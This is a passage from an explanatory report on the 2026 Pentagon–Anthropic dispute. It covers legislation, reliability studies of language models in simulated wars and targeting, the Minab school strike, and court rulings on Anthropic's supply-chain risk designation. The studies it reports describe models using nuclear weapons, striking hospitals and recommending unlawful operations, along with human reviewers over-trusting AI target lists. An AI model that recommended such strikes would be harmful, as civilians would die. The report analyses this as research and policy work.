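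The House passed its version on 22 July by 216 votes to 212. The Senate has not passed its own. A motion to begin debate there failed on 14 July because it needed 60 votes and got 50, with 46 against. Committee staff were negotiating a compromise in November, according to Greenberg Traurig, and no final text is public. If Congress does not finish by 3 January, both bills expire. Their expiry might help the stricter rules, because Reed, whose bill the Senate draft follows, is in line to chair the committee that would write the next bill.

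### Legislators or suppliers

A statute has advantages over a supplier's restriction. It would apply to every model the Pentagon uses, including open models that no supplier controls. Anthropic's exceptions covered only Claude and lost their effect when the department replaced it. Congress can also order the department to keep records and let inspectors see them, which no AI company could do. And voters can remove legislators who set limits they think are wrong.

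The usual reply is that Congress is slow. The directive has governed autonomous weapons since 2012, but the Senate is still debating whether to put the directive's review process into law. In April 2024 the House passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped intelligence and law enforcement agencies from buying much of the data in the naval base example. The Senate never voted on it. Meanwhile, the Pentagon plans to establish an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027, although Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports doubts about whether the defence bill will support it.

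Senators who let the data bill die may have done so because they thought intelligence agencies needed the data, rather than through neglect. If so, a company that refuses to help with such purchases is substituting its own judgement for theirs. This objection would be stronger if Congress had expressly authorised AI surveillance of this kind, but it has mostly left the subject alone, and the executive branch has written its own manuals and directives. Michael objects to company rules that go further than the law, but for now the practical alternative is often a rule that the Pentagon wrote for itself.

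A contract could also keep a supplier's exception in force only until Congress passed a law on the same use, after which the statute would apply. That would answer Amodei's worry about outdated law without giving Anthropic a permanent say over that use.

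## Whether current models are reliable enough for the disputed uses

Existing law mostly leaves commanders and the department's own testers to judge whether a model is good enough for a weapon. Published experiments give little reason to let a general-purpose language model choose targets alone. In simulations, models have used nuclear weapons, attacked hospitals and recommended unlawful operations. But researchers ran those tests on publicly available models, some now old, and no comparable results for Claude Gov are public. The war with Iran has also provided evidence about how well people check AI-assisted target lists when they are in a hurry.

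### How a model can fail in combat

When a model refuses a request, the user at least knows that something has gone wrong. Other errors are harder to notice because the model still gives a fluent answer.

A model can invent a fact, for instance by adding a missile launcher to its summary of a report that never mentioned one. It can also draw a confident conclusion from incomplete data. If the only photograph of a building is seven years old, the model may describe the building as if it still looked the same. The wording of a request can also affect the model's advice. A planner who mentions a deadline may get more aggressive advice than one who does not.

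Automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's suggestion without checking it properly, can make all of these problems worse, especially under time pressure. Testing a model by itself will not reveal this bias, because it depends on who uses the model and how long they have.

### Simulated wars

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games, 12 of them with a deadline. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

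Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Claude never started an all-out nuclear war, and Gemini deliberately chose one once. GPT-5.2 ended up in two, but only because the simulation occasionally replaced a player's action with a more violent one, to imitate accidents and miscommunication. None of the models chose any of the eight concessions on the list, even when losing.

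GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne warns that other features of the scenarios with deadlines may have contributed to the difference. Still, an officer would want to know that a model's advice could change this much with the circumstances described to it.

The percentages are based on only 14 sides played per model, counting both sides of a game against itself. No humans played, so the games cannot show that models are more warlike than people. Payne cites a 2024 experiment that did make this comparison, in which Lamparth and colleagues gave models and national security experts the same crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive, and the framing of the scenario strongly affected their choices. Playing a head of state tests a model's strategic judgement, but the Pentagon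 and Anthropic were arguing about a job that requires telling fighters from civilians, which neither experiment tested.

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) used a simulated air war to test models on decisions closer to targeting. In each simulation, one model controlled all six fictional countries, which fought for 14 turns and chose three actions per turn from a list of 30. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 each went through 30 simulations. LLaMA attacked at least one civilian site, such as a hospital or a refugee camp, in about two-thirds of its simulations, GPT-4o in about a third and Gemini in about a sixth.

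Such attacks were a tiny share of the models' actions. With six countries, 14 turns and three actions per turn, a simulation contained about 252 actions, and even LLaMA averaged only 3.5 civilian strikes. A choice that is rare in any single decision can therefore become likely over a whole campaign. The models also chose more harmful strikes as the simulations went on. The average expected civilian deaths from a strike on a civilian or dual-use site rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. These figures are based on rough estimates from past attacks.

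The list of actions labelled the hospital as a hospital, so Drinkall measured whether a model would attack civilians when told the target was a hospital, not whether it could recognise one from intelligence. The three models are also old now, and none had been adapted for military work.

### Missing information and small models

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 written scenarios from real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed. Military lawyers annotated each scenario. Some involved human shields, or a military target next to a protected building. The researchers also removed 20% to 80% of the tactical details, inserted contradictory reports and imposed time limits.

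The leading closed models mostly made lawful recommendations, but small models designed for battlefield hardware made unlawful ones in nearly 70% of cases. Performance fell sharply when details were missing, and it also fell when the researchers stored the weights at lower precision, which lets a model fit on a smaller computer. Asking a model to write out its reasoning before answering reduced the violations considerably.

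These results support a distinction between using models for advice and using them for autonomous operation. A staff officer can consult a large model in a data centre, but a drone that has lost its radio link needs a model small enough to run on board. A frontier model's good score is weak evidence that the drone's smaller model is reliable. This makes OpenAI's refusal to put its models on such devices easier to understand.

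Written scenarios leave out the work of interpreting an image or a radar signal. Air Force Times cites Pentagon figures, published by Bloomberg in 2024, showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's rate fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. The figures are old and concern image recognition, not Claude. They also measure the analyst and the software separately, although the military uses them together.

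### Whether human review catches the errors

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, the former defence official who commented on Claude's removal, studied automation bias in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from an AI system or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it slightly. Those who knew a little were the most likely to trust it too much, and the bias levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The participants were members of the public in an online exercise, so trained officers might do better, or might do worse when lives depended on speed.

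The number of wrong targets attacked depends on how many errors the reviewers catch. Suppose that software proposes 1,000 targets and 2% of them, or 20, are wrong. If the reviewers catch a share *c* of the errors, the number of wrong targets attacked is 20 × (1 − *c*).

| Human review | Share of errors caught | Wrong targets attacked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20 |
| Hurried approval | 10% | 18 |
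| Careful check against independent information | 90% | 2 |
| Equally careful check, but half the errors come from a database the reviewers also trust | 45% | 11 |

The rates are invented for illustration because the Pentagon has not published the real ones. In the last row, the reviewers are as diligent as in the row above, but they miss all ten errors in their own database. Adding more reviewers who use the same database would not catch these errors.

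Careful review also takes time. If each target takes two hours, a list of 1,000 takes 2,000 hours, and finishing it in a day would require 250 people working eight-hour shifts. At five minutes per target, 11 people could do it. Marcus, in *There are no heroes in commercial AI*, refers to reports of AI selecting 80 targets an hour and doubts that people can verify them well at that pace, which would give a single reviewer 45 seconds for each.

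The same problem is worse in mass surveillance, because nearly everyone searched is innocent. In the naval base example, the office had data on 300,000 phones and was looking for one spy. If the model wrongly flagged only 1% of the owners, about 3,000 innocent people would come under suspicion. None of the experiments described here tested models on this kind of search, so there is much less evidence on reliability for surveillance than for weapons.

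### AI in the Iran campaign

*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior US officials have confirmed that Maven helped identify the most important targets in Iran and choose the weapons. Claude's part is known mainly from press reports. Marcus quotes a Washington Post report that Maven, "powered by Claude", suggested hundreds of targets with precise coordinates and ranked them by importance. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) adds that Claude drafted legal justifications for the strikes.

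US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* gives roughly 1,000 as the number Claude suggested that day. This may confuse targets suggested with targets struck, because the Post reported only "hundreds" of suggestions. By 6 April, the number struck had reportedly reached 13,000.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February, the first day of the war, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. At least 156 people died, including 120 children, according to Drop Site News reporting in WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026). Other counts are higher. NPR confirmed that a preliminary Pentagon investigation had found the United States responsible, though Trump at one point blamed Iran.

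NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* summarises Bloomberg's interviews with more than two dozen current and former US officials about the causes. The school stood on land that once belonged to a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. By 2017, walls and separate entrances divided it from the base. An analyst noted changes at the site in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as military. Maven received the old classification along with other potential targets, and the school became a recommended target for the first day.

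Several safeguards could still have caught the error, but the order for an overwhelming attack had left less time for checks, and Hegseth's cuts had reduced Central Command's civilian-harm team from ten people to one. No specialist from that team reviewed the site. Some officials also told Bloomberg that staff had relied too heavily on Maven, expecting it to flag outdated intelligence.

Palantir answered that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that no evidence showed its software was at fault. Both accounts could be accurate, because software can work as its contract specifies while its users assume it performs a check that it was not built to perform.

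CNN's sources described a somewhat different failure. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* recounts their claim that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that staff ignored them for "expediency". If those alerts appeared in Maven, it is odd that other staff were waiting for Maven to warn them. The alerts may have been in a different system, or different people may have made different mistakes. In both accounts, though, human approval failed to provide an independent check.

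Nothing public proves that Claude proposed the school, ranked it or wrote a justification for attacking it. Marcus thought it "fairly likely" that Claude played a role, because Maven used the model and the strike came on the first day. His suspicion is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weak because Maven combines many tools and data sources. The school's old classification as a military site also predates Claude.

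The Pentagon's full report on the Iran school strike might settle the question, but it does not appear to have been released. Officials said it was nearly complete and that Hegseth's advisers wanted to hold it until after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

### Amodei's comment on the strike

In June, Bloomberg asked Amodei about Claude's part in the strike. He called it "a really terrible thing to happen" and said Anthropic did not know exactly how the military had used its models. He still said the use had not violated the company's policies, because the principle was that "a human makes the final decision", and he thought the military had followed it. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026) objected that he could not know whether the military had followed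 the principle without knowing what Claude had done.

The objection is right about the facts of this strike, but Amodei's reading of the policy is consistent with what Anthropic had always said. If a person approved the attack on the school, Claude could have recommended it without breaching the exception.

That makes Minab a hard case for Anthropic's position, which relied on a person to catch Claude's mistakes. The people responsible missed a mistake that was visible in commercial satellite images. The exception does not require that the person have enough time, a second source of information or the staff to check a list. A UN-backed fact-finding mission later found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. An attack can evidently satisfy Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons and still be unlawful.

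### The Pentagon's replies

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that AI helped his staff process huge amounts of information quickly but that humans kept final authority over what to attack and when. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* found no reporting that an AI system had independently decided to attack the school. This is a good answer to the charge that the military has handed decisions to machines, but it does not address how carefully people make those decisions when a list contains a thousand targets. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who supported Anthropic's red lines, told a workshop at Stanford, "You may have a thousand targets, but are they the right targets?"

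The department can also point to the tests it runs before approving each version of Claude. These tests should be more informative than experiments on public models, because the evaluators have the military version and know what it will be used for. But the department has not published the error rates, and the California court did not describe a test of rushed officers using the model to work through a long list. Such a test matters because a model that passes every test on its own could still contribute to a disaster like Minab when officers use it in a hurry.

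The strongest reply is that people make terrible targeting errors without AI. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, because US databases still listed the embassy at its old address. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, made a similar argument about the strike in Minab, based on interviews with former military officials and people familiar with the campaign. Human analysts had compiled the target list over decades and missed the school, although an internet search would have found it. Albergotti thought AI was unlikely to make this mistake because it can search far more information than a team of analysts.

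His account of where the bad information came from is convincing. But he wrote in March, six months before officials cited by Bloomberg described the excessive reliance on Maven. A human error in a database also does not excuse a process that failed to check it. The comparison with human targeting should include the number of attacks as well. If a slower team without AI proposed 200 targets and got 4% of them wrong, it would attack eight wrong targets, compared with 18 for the faster process with hurried approval, even though the slower team's error rate is twice as high. It would also hit far fewer military targets, and a commander might reasonably fear what the enemy would do with the rest.

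The military has responded to Minab by using AI for checking as well. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* reports that Central Command has tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. Palantir has added tools that look for reasons to disqualify a target. A false alarm from such a tool takes up an analyst's time or spares a legitimate target, while a false recommendation can lead to civilian deaths. The same model might therefore be reliable enough to check a target list but not to write one. Neither use would breach Anthropic's exceptions as long as a person decided whether to attack.

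## How the courts treated a supplier's restrictions as a security risk

Two courts heard Anthropic's challenges and disagreed about whether the government could lawfully treat the company as a supply-chain risk. Neither decided whether Claude was fit for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. In August 2026 a California judge struck down the designation under Section 3252. In September the appeals court in Washington upheld the one under FASCSA, so the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude still stands. The wording of the two statutes explains much of the difference, but the judges also drew opposite conclusions from the same events about why Hegseth had acted.

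### Why there are two cases

Hegseth relied on both statutes when he designated Anthropic on 3 March. According to Hickey's *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (2026), a company excluded under FASCSA has 60 days from the notice to ask the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, to review the decision. No other court can hear such a challenge. *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (Dorf on Law, 2026) explains that Anthropic had to take its other federal claims to a district court because the D.C. Circuit generally cannot be the first court to hear them.

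The California case was therefore much broader. It covered the Section 3252 designation, Trump's order to every federal agency, and Hegseth's post barring military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic. The Washington case concerned only the exclusion under FASCSA.

The courts disagreed from the start. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction in California, calling the government's conduct "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation" and "Orwellian", according to Law360's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War et al* (2026). Her order restored the situation as it was before 27 February.

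On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the FASCSA designation while it considered the case. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* quotes the judges acknowledging "novel and difficult questions", including what counts as a supply-chain risk. But according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing the military's AI supply during a war. They agreed to hear the case quickly, and Lin declined to pause her own case in the meantime.

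### The two definitions

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gives the Section 3252 definition in full. National Law Review quotes the main parts of the FASCSA definition, as does *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court.

| | Section 3252 | FASCSA |
|---|---|---|
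| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
| What they might do it to | A national security system | Certain information technology products |
| The effect | To "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" the system's function | To "deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" the product's operation |

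Congress passed the older law in 2010 because it feared that a global technology industry had left the Pentagon open to attack. The Senate committee wrote about counterfeit parts and malicious code. The department's 2012 instructions described the danger as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements".

Under either law, the secretary must find that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. FASCSA also normally gives the supplier notice and a chance to respond first. The secretary can skip that step by finding an urgent national security interest, which Hegseth did.

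"Any person" includes an American company, while "an adversary" suggests an enemy. The verbs mattered at least as much. To "subvert" a system is nearly always hostile, but people can "manipulate" a machine just by operating it.

### Lin's ruling on the designation

Lin decided the California case on 27 August without a trial because the two sides did not dispute the main facts. Michael had argued in his memorandum that Anthropic's terms amounted to "an operational veto" and that this met the definition in Section 3252. Lin disagreed, writing that the law is aimed at "covert acts or hacks, not overt, public positions regarding contract terms".

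The government's lawyers argued that the company's public hostility made sabotage more likely. Lin could not see why a supplier that openly insisted on its usage limits would secretly poison its model. She thought that if a secretary could designate any supplier he found too arrogant or difficult to trust, the statute's limits would mean nothing.

The department can act before any sabotage occurs, so the government's argument had some basis. But the department needed a reason to suspect this particular company, and Lin found none. Thayer, of the America First Policy Institute, agreed with her that invoking "national security" cannot end judicial review, but objected that she had discounted what the military must be able to demand from an essential supplier. That objection concerns what the law should allow, and does little to show that an open contract dispute meets a definition that requires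 an adversary.

The department had also broken its own rules. Its regulations require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote this one while he was negotiating with Anthropic. He finished it on the first working day after Hegseth's announcement, and Hegseth signed the designation a day later. The statute requires a discussion of less intrusive measures, but Hegseth told six congressional committees only that none were available.

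Lin concluded that the stated reasons were probably a pretext. On 17 March Michael had sworn that Anthropic's leaders were reasonably likely to alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. In his second declaration, a week later, he dropped that claim and discussed only the risk from new versions. His description of the company as a hostile party was also hard to reconcile with his email of 4 March, in which he told Amodei they were close to a deal, and with the government's interest in Mythos. According to news reports in the court record, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began using that model around April.

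### Retaliation and due process

The First Amendment protects companies that criticise the government, including those that sell to it. Under the test Lin applied, Anthropic had to show that its speech was a substantial motive for the government's actions. The government then had to prove that it would have taken the same actions without that speech.

Much of the evidence of motive came from the officials themselves. Hegseth attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his post, and Michael complained in his memorandum that the company had "opted to publicly spat with DoW". Officials announced the penalties on social media a day after Amodei's public refusal, before the formal process had begun. According to Lin, the restrictions had been in place for two years without anyone at the department calling them a security risk.

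The government replied that it would have assessed the same risk if Anthropic had refused in private. Lin thought one of the government's own filings contradicted this. In it, the department said it feared secret changes to Claude "regardless of DoW's contractual rights", which implied that the alleged danger would have remained even if Anthropic had signed. Her point is good but not conclusive. Hegseth had offered to drop his threat if the company accepted his terms, and he may have seen its refusal as a sign of how it would train later models.

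Courts usually give the government more freedom when it acts as an employer or a customer. Lin held that this did not apply here, because a customer has no power to tell thousands of other companies whom they may deal with. She added that the government would have lost even under the more lenient test, since its measures went far beyond any risk to military systems. When she asked whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would be unconstitutional, the government's lawyer was reluctant to answer yes or no.

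Lin ruled that due process required the government to give Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before labelling the company a security risk and barring it from federal work. She relied partly on *Hesai*, a D.C. Circuit decision issued nine days earlier, which required notice before the Pentagon labelled a firm a "Chinese military company". Notice could have made a practical difference because Anthropic could have explained, before Hegseth signed anything, that it had no access to a model already in use.

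Lin rejected the claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she cleared several agencies that had not taken part or had taken only temporary steps. Otherwise she ruled for Anthropic, decided to make the injunction permanent and refused the government a seven-day delay. Anthropic had estimated that the measures, if restored, would cost it "multiple billions of dollars" of revenue in 2026. Her ruling still left the department "free to select the AI vendor of its choice".

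### The appeals court's reasoning

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the D.C. Circuit's opinion of 25 September, and Judge Neomi Rao joined him. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

According to CCIA, the majority chose the dictionary meaning "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" for "manipulate" and read "deny" as "to decline to grant or allow". Under those definitions, Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model to refuse a task, and the refusal denies the user that function.

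Anthropic objected that the words "sabotage" and "maliciously" show that Congress had bad motives in mind for the whole list. The majority answered that people often manipulate things without meaning harm, and that what mattered was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". The judges could accept that Lin had reasonably found no bad motive, because motive was relevant under the narrower wording of Section 3252 but not under FASCSA.

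The judges then asked whether Hegseth's assessment of the risk was reasonable, and gave him considerable deference because it concerned national security. Bot Mutiny reports that they found "ample support" for it in Anthropic's control over training and in Claude's earlier refusals. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, relaying Reuters, reports that they accepted the Pentagon's argument that the company's safety restrictions could compromise military operations. They did not have to find that the restrictions were likely to do so.

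Anthropic argued that ending its contracts would have been a less intrusive measure, since it would not have branded the company a threat. The majority doubted this because it thought the stigma would have been just as great if the department had ended the contracts and given the same security reasons. It also noted that Anthropic's valuation had reportedly passed $900 billion since the exclusion. That suggests the company survived the label, though Lin had pointed out that her injunction was blocking most of the government's measures for much of that time.

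The majority also accepted the lack of notice. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains that the judges cited the urgency of national security, with the Iran war beginning within days of the dispute. They added that Anthropic could respond afterwards, and that its answers had not changed Hegseth's mind. This is one of the weaker parts of the ruling. Hegseth had publicly called his decision final on 27 February, so his later refusal to reconsider is poor evidence of what he would have done had he heard from Anthropic first.

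The majority also rejected the retaliation claim, in a passage that Reason reprints. It agreed that the First Amendment protected Anthropic's advocacy and that the exclusion had harmed the company, but found "no causal connection between the two". Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, yet the department gave it a contract in July 2025. Negotiations continued after Amodei published his long essay in January 2026. Hegseth acted only after the company refused the all-lawful-use term, and the majority thought his "pungent" post was mostly a complaint about that refusal.

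### Whether both courts can be right about speech

The two courts ruled on different sets of measures. Lin considered the government's measures together. A refused contract term explains why the Pentagon would stop buying Claude, but not why the housing finance agency had to stop as well, or why a company that sells boots to the army could not use Claude to write its advertisements. Those last two measures look much more like punishment. The D.C. Circuit considered only the exclusion from the department's own supply chain, which a buyer might well have wanted for business reasons.

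The courts' rulings on the two designations are harder to reconcile. Hegseth signed both designations on the same day and drew on the same memorandum by Michael. On 3 September, the government told the D.C. Circuit that they were "distinct agency actions", according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). The legal tests do differ, but it would be odd if Hegseth had retaliated in one document and not the other.

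Michael's remarks on CNBC on 20 November gave the majority some support. According to Freedom Bunker, he called Anthropic a risk because "they don't want to do the things that we need them to do". His examples were bans on battlefield management and weapons development. Neither is one of the two exceptions, and Anthropic had agreed in the negotiations to drop most of its other restrictions. His explanation makes retaliation for speech seem less likely, but it also makes the security finding look like a disagreement over terms.

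### Henderson's dissent and a hard case

Henderson thought FASCSA did not authorise the exclusion, so she did not decide the question of speech. Lawyers commonly interpret a general phrase at the end of a list by the specific words before it. Because "or otherwise manipulate" follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", she limited it to "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She found support for this reading in the law's history, which was concerned with "nefarious actors". Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words pointed to other threats.

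An example with an ordinary product shows how much the two readings differ. Suppose a company sells the army a program that plans routes for supply drones. The manual and the contract both say it will not plot a route within five kilometres of a civilian airport. The army tests the program, buys it and uses it for a year. Then troops are cut off at a captured airport, and the program will not plot a delivery route to them.

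On the majority's reading, the company has manipulated the software, because it set the program up to work this way, and the program has denied the army a function it wanted. It makes no difference that the company announced the limit or that it wanted to protect airliners. The secretary would still have to find that excluding the company was necessary and that no milder measure would work, but the court would defer to him on both findings.

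Henderson would say that nobody deceived the army. The army could negotiate, buy another program or end the contract, but it could not declare the company a supply-chain risk. Lin's reading of Section 3252 leads to the same result.

If the company had deliberately hidden the limit, the majority would have reached the same answer, but Henderson probably would not have, because she thought the law was aimed at concealment.

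If the limit appears only in the contract and the program will plot any route, it is hard to see what the company has manipulated, even on the majority's reading, unless it might build the limit into a later version. Anthropic's two exceptions were only in its contract, so the ruling depends heavily on the majority's view that the company was willing and able to train its model to enforce the contract's terms.

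The majority's position has some merit. The troops at the airport are in the same trouble whatever the company's motive. Congress also attached "maliciously" to only one of the verbs, which suggests that it did not require malice for all of them.

But Henderson's reading fits the statute better, because the majority's definition covers too much. Even if the army had asked for the airport limit, the company would still have "manipulated" the program by adding it. If every feature that controls a product counts as manipulation, the definition cannot separate dangerous suppliers from ordinary ones, and "sabotage" adds nothing to the list. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether the ruling might even reach a cloud company that threatens to cut off a government customer over unpaid bills.

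Her reading leaves a gap, because an honest supplier's limit can endanger an operation and the department would have only its ordinary contract powers to deal with it. The government argued in California that those powers do not work well against a subcontractor, which is a fair point because the Pentagon got Claude largely through other companies. Lin replied that Michael's memorandum had never mentioned this problem and that ordinary procurement rules seem to cover subcontractors. One such rule stops contractors from giving most subcontracts above $45,000 to a company the government has debarred. But debarment has its own procedures and would be a clumsy way to deal with a supplier that had done nothing wrong.

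### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) summarises its four arguments. The company says that the majority's definition gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that Hegseth justified skipping the required notice with "a single conclusory sentence". It argues that an American company has received less protection than the court's precedents give to alleged foreign terrorist organisations. It also says that the majority ignored the department's own statements about Anthropic's speech, which Lin had treated as direct evidence of retaliation.

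The petition cites fifteen supporting briefs, from groups including 149 former judges, former national security officials and trade associations. The briefs show wide concern about the designation, but they date from the earlier stage of the case and so do not address the majority's reasoning. The America First Policy Institute, however, urged the court to refuse a rehearing, citing Anthropic's own warnings about the dangers of frontier models, according to *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026).

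The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal question of broad significance, as Foretek (2026) reported. That is hard to reconcile with the panel's remark in April about novel and difficult questions. The government could better argue that few suppliers are ever likely to be in Anthropic's position, although the majority's definition is not limited to AI companies or to suppliers in a dispute with a secretary.

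Full-court rehearings are rare, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer thinks this request has a better chance than most because of the dissent and the conflict with the California ruling. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, considers a rehearing likely. Morse notes that the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending when the article appeared on 20 November.

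Even if Anthropic wins, Claude might not return quickly. If the full court found only that the department failed to give proper notice, it could leave the exclusion in place while the department redid the procedure, as the D.C. Circuit did with the label in *Hesai*. To have the exclusion removed altogether, Anthropic probably needs the court to adopt Henderson's reading of the statute or to find retaliation.

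In the California case, the government appealed against the March injunction on 2 April but did not ask for an emergency order to suspend it. Both sides then agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled. According to *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (Wilczynski, Farrell and Hefter, 2026), the appeal was still open in October. It is unclear whether the government has also appealed against Lin's August judgment.

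### The bans still in force

Only one of the four measures against Anthropic, the FASCSA designation, remains in force. Adevărul likewise reported on 20 November that the broader ban was no longer in force but that the exclusion under procurement law still was.

| Measure | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Trump's order that all federal agencies stop using Anthropic's products | Lin ruled against the agencies that had acted on it; any agency may still choose another supplier by lawful means |
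| Hegseth's ban on commercial activity between military contractors and Anthropic | No longer in force; the government conceded that no statute allowed it |
| Designation under Section 3252 | No longer in force; the appeal against the earlier injunction was open in October |
| Designation under FASCSA | In force for the Pentagon's systems and for contractors' work on its contracts; rehearing request pending |

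The surviving ban applies to contractors through a standard clause that forbids using an excluded product "as part of the performance of the contract". A company that writes missile software for the Pentagon cannot use Claude for that work, but it may use Claude to design a washing machine for the public. National Law Review describes a less clear case, in which a personnel or accounting system runs on Claude and serves the whole company, including the staff who work on the missile software. Neither the clause nor the September ruling makes clear whether the ban covers such a system, so some contractors may stop using Claude entirely to be safe.

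## What control suppliers keep after the dispute

AI companies can still refuse to sell to the Pentagon, and they still largely decide how to train their models. But during 2026 they lost most of their chance to sell models with conditions attached, because the Pentagon made the all-lawful-use term its standard and found eight suppliers willing to accept lawful use in some form. The difficulty of replacing Anthropic delayed its removal until about a month after the deadline, but Anthropic did not get better terms.

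### Selling and training

No AI company has had to supply a model against its will. Hegseth threatened Anthropic with the Defense Production Act in February but did not carry out the threat.

A company has less freedom after it signs. Business Law Today explains that contracts under the standard procurement rules include a disputes clause, which obliges the contractor to keep working during a dispute. Stopping work could put the company in breach and would damage the performance record that officials consult before awarding later contracts. Agreements to develop prototypes, like those the four AI companies signed in July 2025, often fall outside these rules, so a supplier's right to stop depends on what it negotiated.

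Google had an easier exit from the original Project Maven. After more than 3,000 employees protested against the work, it honored the contract but did not seek another. Over the next three years it won other government work, including detecting corrosion on Navy ships and part of a large CIA cloud contract. Anthropic also offered an orderly departure, but Hegseth designated it anyway. The designation followed a failed negotiation and a public quarrel, so a company that lets a contract expire may run a much smaller risk.

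Suppliers can still train their models to decline some work, but doing so may now give the department legal grounds to exclude them. The appeals court in Washington treated Anthropic's ability to train refusals into Claude as a reason to exclude the company, even though it had been open about its limits. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether the same reasoning would cover a logistics contractor that refuses to send employees into a war zone without enough protection.

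### The General Services Administration's clause

Contract terms are where suppliers lost the most control. OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed to "lawful" use by the end of February, according to Michigan Public, and the May agreements applied similar terms to the classified networks. It is unclear how many older contracts officials had amended by Hegseth's July deadline.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the federal government, then tried to write a similar term into its own contracts. On 6 March, three days after the date on Anthropic's designation, it released a draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The draft gave the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" during the contract. It also barred the system from refusing a request because of the supplier's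 "discretionary policies", though this rule did not require the supplier to retrain the model or alter its weights. A supplier could comply by switching off a filter, but it might have no way to remove a trained refusal without retraining. The draft would therefore have removed contractual limits and filters more effectively than refusals built into the model.

FedScoop's *GSA extends comments on sweeping AI clause after industry pushback* noted that the licence resembled the term at issue in the Anthropic dispute. Kelsey Hayes, a government contracts lawyer, called the attempt to override suppliers' commercial terms "jaw-dropping". The draft is dated February, and Jessica Tillipman, the procurement scholar who criticised regulation by contract, thought officials had been working on it for some time, so GSA may not have been reacting to Anthropic, despite the timing.

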